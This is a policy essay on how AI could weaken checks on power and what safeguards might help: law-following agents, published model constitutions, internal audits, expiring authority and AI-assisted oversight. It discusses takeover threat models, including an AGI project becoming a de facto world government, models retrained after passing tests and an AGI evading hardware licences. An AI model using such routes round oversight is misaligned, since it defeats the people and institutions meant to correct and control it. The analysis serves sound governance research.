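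Suppose an illegal operation needs 500 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Using many AI agents would not by itself restore the lost protection, because copies of one model tend to respond alike. Either nearly all would refuse or nearly all would comply, depending on their training.

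The threat of punishment would also weaken. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. More than 40 scholars discussed such problems in Cambridge in August 2025. They disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies, but few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI less than it deters human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

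### When a project can ignore a ruling

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it recommends. Hadshar and Davidson had already raised the same problem about a single Western project. They had seen no plan that convincingly explained what would make the project keep obeying its limits after it had become very powerful.

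Forethought argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. If developers can make AGI follow rules reliably, somebody must choose the rules, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and any later systems it built. If progress after that was fast, long-lasting and confined to the project, nobody else could match the project's abilities. The project might decide to share power, but nobody could force it to. Forethought treats this as a possibility worth preparing for, and each of the three conditions on progress could fail.

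A private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government has far more force and can take it over. No one in the country has that power over a government project, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, to get access to the model. Forethought thinks these threats would be less effective against an international project, which would have more force and fewer outside rivals, and might include the whole chip supply chain.

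| Who could apply pressure | National project | International project |
|---|---|---|
| Police, soldiers and officials | Could enforce a court order until AI replaced them | Work for the member governments, above all the host |
| Funders | The legislature, unless the project earns its own money | Each member, by withholding its share |
| Chip suppliers | Foreign governments could block deliveries | Mostly members, so outsiders have less to withhold |
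| Foreign armed forces | Rivals, and perhaps alarmed allies | Fewer rivals, facing a stronger alliance |

Members of an international project could thus restrain each other better than outsiders could restrain all of them. The nine founders in the Intelsat plan do not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so they would not control the whole supply chain. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and would hesitate to withhold chips. Withholding them would also work slowly, since chips already installed would keep running. In either kind of project, a judgment or treaty is easiest to enforce while the project still needs other people's labour, money and equipment.

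Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to prolong that dependence. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with several companies that would refine and sell them. A rule could also require a leading developer to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A government could repeal the rule, but it could not easily take back weights the developer had already sold. The rule would help less in a takeoff, because a tenfold lead that took about a year to build in the early 2020s might then take weeks. Selling weights also gives thieves more places to steal them from.

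### Remedies and their deadlines

| Remedy | Who must adopt it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that refuse unlawful orders | The legislature, or the treaty's members | Before agents work in the armed forces, policing or intelligence |
| Published rules for model behaviour | Developers, or governments as their customers | Before each model enters service |
| Internal audit | The legislature, or the treaty's members | Before the project's first large training run |
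| Authority that expires | The legislature, or the treaty's negotiators | While the weaker parties can still refuse consent |
| AI for legislatures, courts and auditors | The institutions themselves, with money from the legislature | No later than the executive gets comparable systems |

In the United States, Forethought sees the defence and intelligence bills that Congress must pass each year as a chance to set rules on the government's use of AI. But strict rules could slow that use while a foreign rival pressed ahead, so Forethought prefers safeguards that reduce capability only a little.

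### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in sensitive roles should serve their superiors only within the law. An agent would refuse orders to break core constitutional or criminal law, and would not break those laws when carrying out lawful orders. Existing models can read statutes and court rulings, so programmers would not have to translate the law into code. An agency could deploy an agent only after evaluators had tested how reliably it obeyed the law and it had reached a minimum score.

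A president who controlled the model could have engineers retrain it after the test. The law could make that harder by imposing duties on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent that does not follow the law. The president would then need engineers willing to commit an offence. This would restore some of the check that human refusal provides, though few engineers would be involved and the president could promise them pardons. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting courts cancel the legal effect of a lawless agent's decisions. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked proof of passing the test. If banks, state governments and companies did the same, a president would have to corrupt many systems instead of one.

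Someone must also decide what the law means. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding and other harsh methods for the CIA's interrogators, so an agent that relied on the government's lawyers would have taken part. In February 2025 President Trump ordered executive employees not to advance, in their official work, any legal interpretation that contradicted his or the attorney general's. An agent bound by that order would refuse very little that he wanted. It could instead predict how independent courts would rule, but prediction is hardest in new situations, where AI is likely to raise the most questions. Participants in the Cambridge workshop doubted that perfect obedience to every law was desirable, since legislators often write rules expecting officials to use discretion.

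An international project could choose among several legal systems. Its treaty could require models to refuse any act that breached the treaty, as interpreted by the project's own tribunal, and let that rule be changed only if most founders consented. A single government could not then lawfully change the rule, whereas a president might be able to in a national project. But the founders could still change it together, and the host might still retrain a stolen copy.

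Governments can also reserve some decisions for humans. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise dangerous actions and limiting how much autonomous force one person may command.

### Rules that outsiders can read

If a developer publishes how it wants its models to behave, outsiders can notice when a model behaves differently. Anthropic announced one such document, which it uses in training, in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The document itself, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can check the result, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

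The rules have gaps where a government project would need them most. They cover Anthropic's general-access models, and the preface says some specialised models do not fully fit them. Training is also imperfect, so Claude may not always behave as intended.

Askell and Carlsmith deliberately leave the developer able to change the model. Claude may refuse to take part in something abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, but it must not use lies or sabotage to stop legitimate overseers from pausing or retraining it. They reason that training may have given a model bad values without anyone knowing, so people must be able to correct it. But a government that lawfully took over the developer could use the same openness to correction to give the model worse values. Claude would not owe this cooperation to thieves who stole the model, or to a faction inside Anthropic that bypassed its official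 procedures. It would be much harder to judge a takeover that was legally authorised but had an unlawful purpose.

Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Claude's constitution does not say who may change it or must approve a change, though he thinks it is too early to make changes difficult. A court also cannot hold Anthropic to it. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a training tool, not a binding statement or a source of legal liability. Congress could try to dictate what such documents contain, but Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that this would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Congress would probably have more freedom to set conditions for models the government buys.

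A secret project could give an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The auditor could then detect an unauthorised change without seeing the weights, but only by checking the fingerprint against the model in use.

### Auditors inside the project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an audit team within a US government project, possibly under a special inspector general of the kind Congress created to monitor reconstruction in Afghanistan. The team would check whether the project followed its safety rules and look for ways those rules could fail. Separate staff would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. A supermajority of a civilian board with legal powers from Congress would have to approve each new large training run, the first internal use of a model and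 any expansion of the model's access to other systems.

Any technical employee could also halt a training run immediately, much as a Toyota worker can stop a production line, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior people. This would give employees a formal way to refuse to continue. This safeguard would weaken as AI took over the research, because fewer employees would understand what was happening.

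The proposal deals with accidents and loss of control, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power out of its scope. To catch political abuse, auditors would also need to see who was using the models and for what. The 2025 dismissals and the *Slaughter* ruling suggest that a president could dismiss the inspector and probably the board's members. The audit team would be safer in an international project if no single government could remove the team's head. It should also report directly to every member government, since managers who controlled the model could change the version the auditors tested.

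### Authority that expires

Expiry clauses shift the burden to those who want the project to continue, who must win fresh consent. Forethought recommends them for government AI projects and proposes interim terms for an international one, partly because nobody yet knows how to design a good government for a world with AGI. People could choose permanent terms later, with AGI's help.

The effect of a time limit depends on what happens when it expires. Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, so delay did not end the United States' dominant position. An AGI treaty could instead set a date on which the project would lose its right to train or use its most advanced models, and a legislature could do the same for a national project. Either deadline would put pressure on the project's supporters, but it might also make them rush to gain a decisive lead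 before it arrived.

A project that no longer needed anyone's consent could ignore the date. Chips could enforce it for a while if they stopped working without a regularly renewed licence. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss similar controls built into hardware, which would keep working if the model's rules changed. The licences would have to come from someone the project did not control, such as a court or several governments. Even then, a capable enough AGI might find a way round the licences or design chips that didn't need them.

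### Could AI make oversight stronger?

AI could also give overseers more power than they have ever had over human officials. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they create records automatically and often write out their reasoning. Other AI systems could search those records and send anything suspicious to a court or a congressional committee. Before deploying a model, evaluators could give it thousands of illegal orders and count how often it refused, which no army can do with its soldiers. A leader also couldn't make a model that passed obey by threatening a career or family, as they could with a human official.

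O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether developers could make government AI obey court orders and congressional subpoenas automatically. An injunction might then stop an operation within seconds, and a committee might receive within minutes records that agencies now withhold for years. The system would need to verify that an order was genuine and let the government appeal quickly, because a mistaken order would also take effect at once.

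Courts and legislatures would need capable AI of their own. Judges often defer to the executive because they lack its expertise, and AI could give them much of that expertise. Forethought wants to expand technical capacity at the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory body that Congress closed in 1995. But faster analysis would not help a committee whose majority did not want to investigate, or a court that could not see the evidence.

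Governments would have to preserve that evidence. According to Forethought, government contracts with AI companies often require the companies to retain no data. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs that would count as federal records. An agency could still delete them, as the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes, so an independent institution should hold copies. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record, because the model can reach an answer without writing down every step.

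The overseers' own AI could be compromised too. If the project supplied the model that checked its work, whoever controlled the project's AI could also alter the overseers' model. Congress and the courts could reduce this danger by buying models from several developers and running them on computers they controlled. A single national project, or an international one that banned frontier training elsewhere, would leave overseers with fewer suppliers. Either project would therefore have to give overseers models nearly as capable as its own, and enough computing power to run them, before the gap in capability grew too wide.
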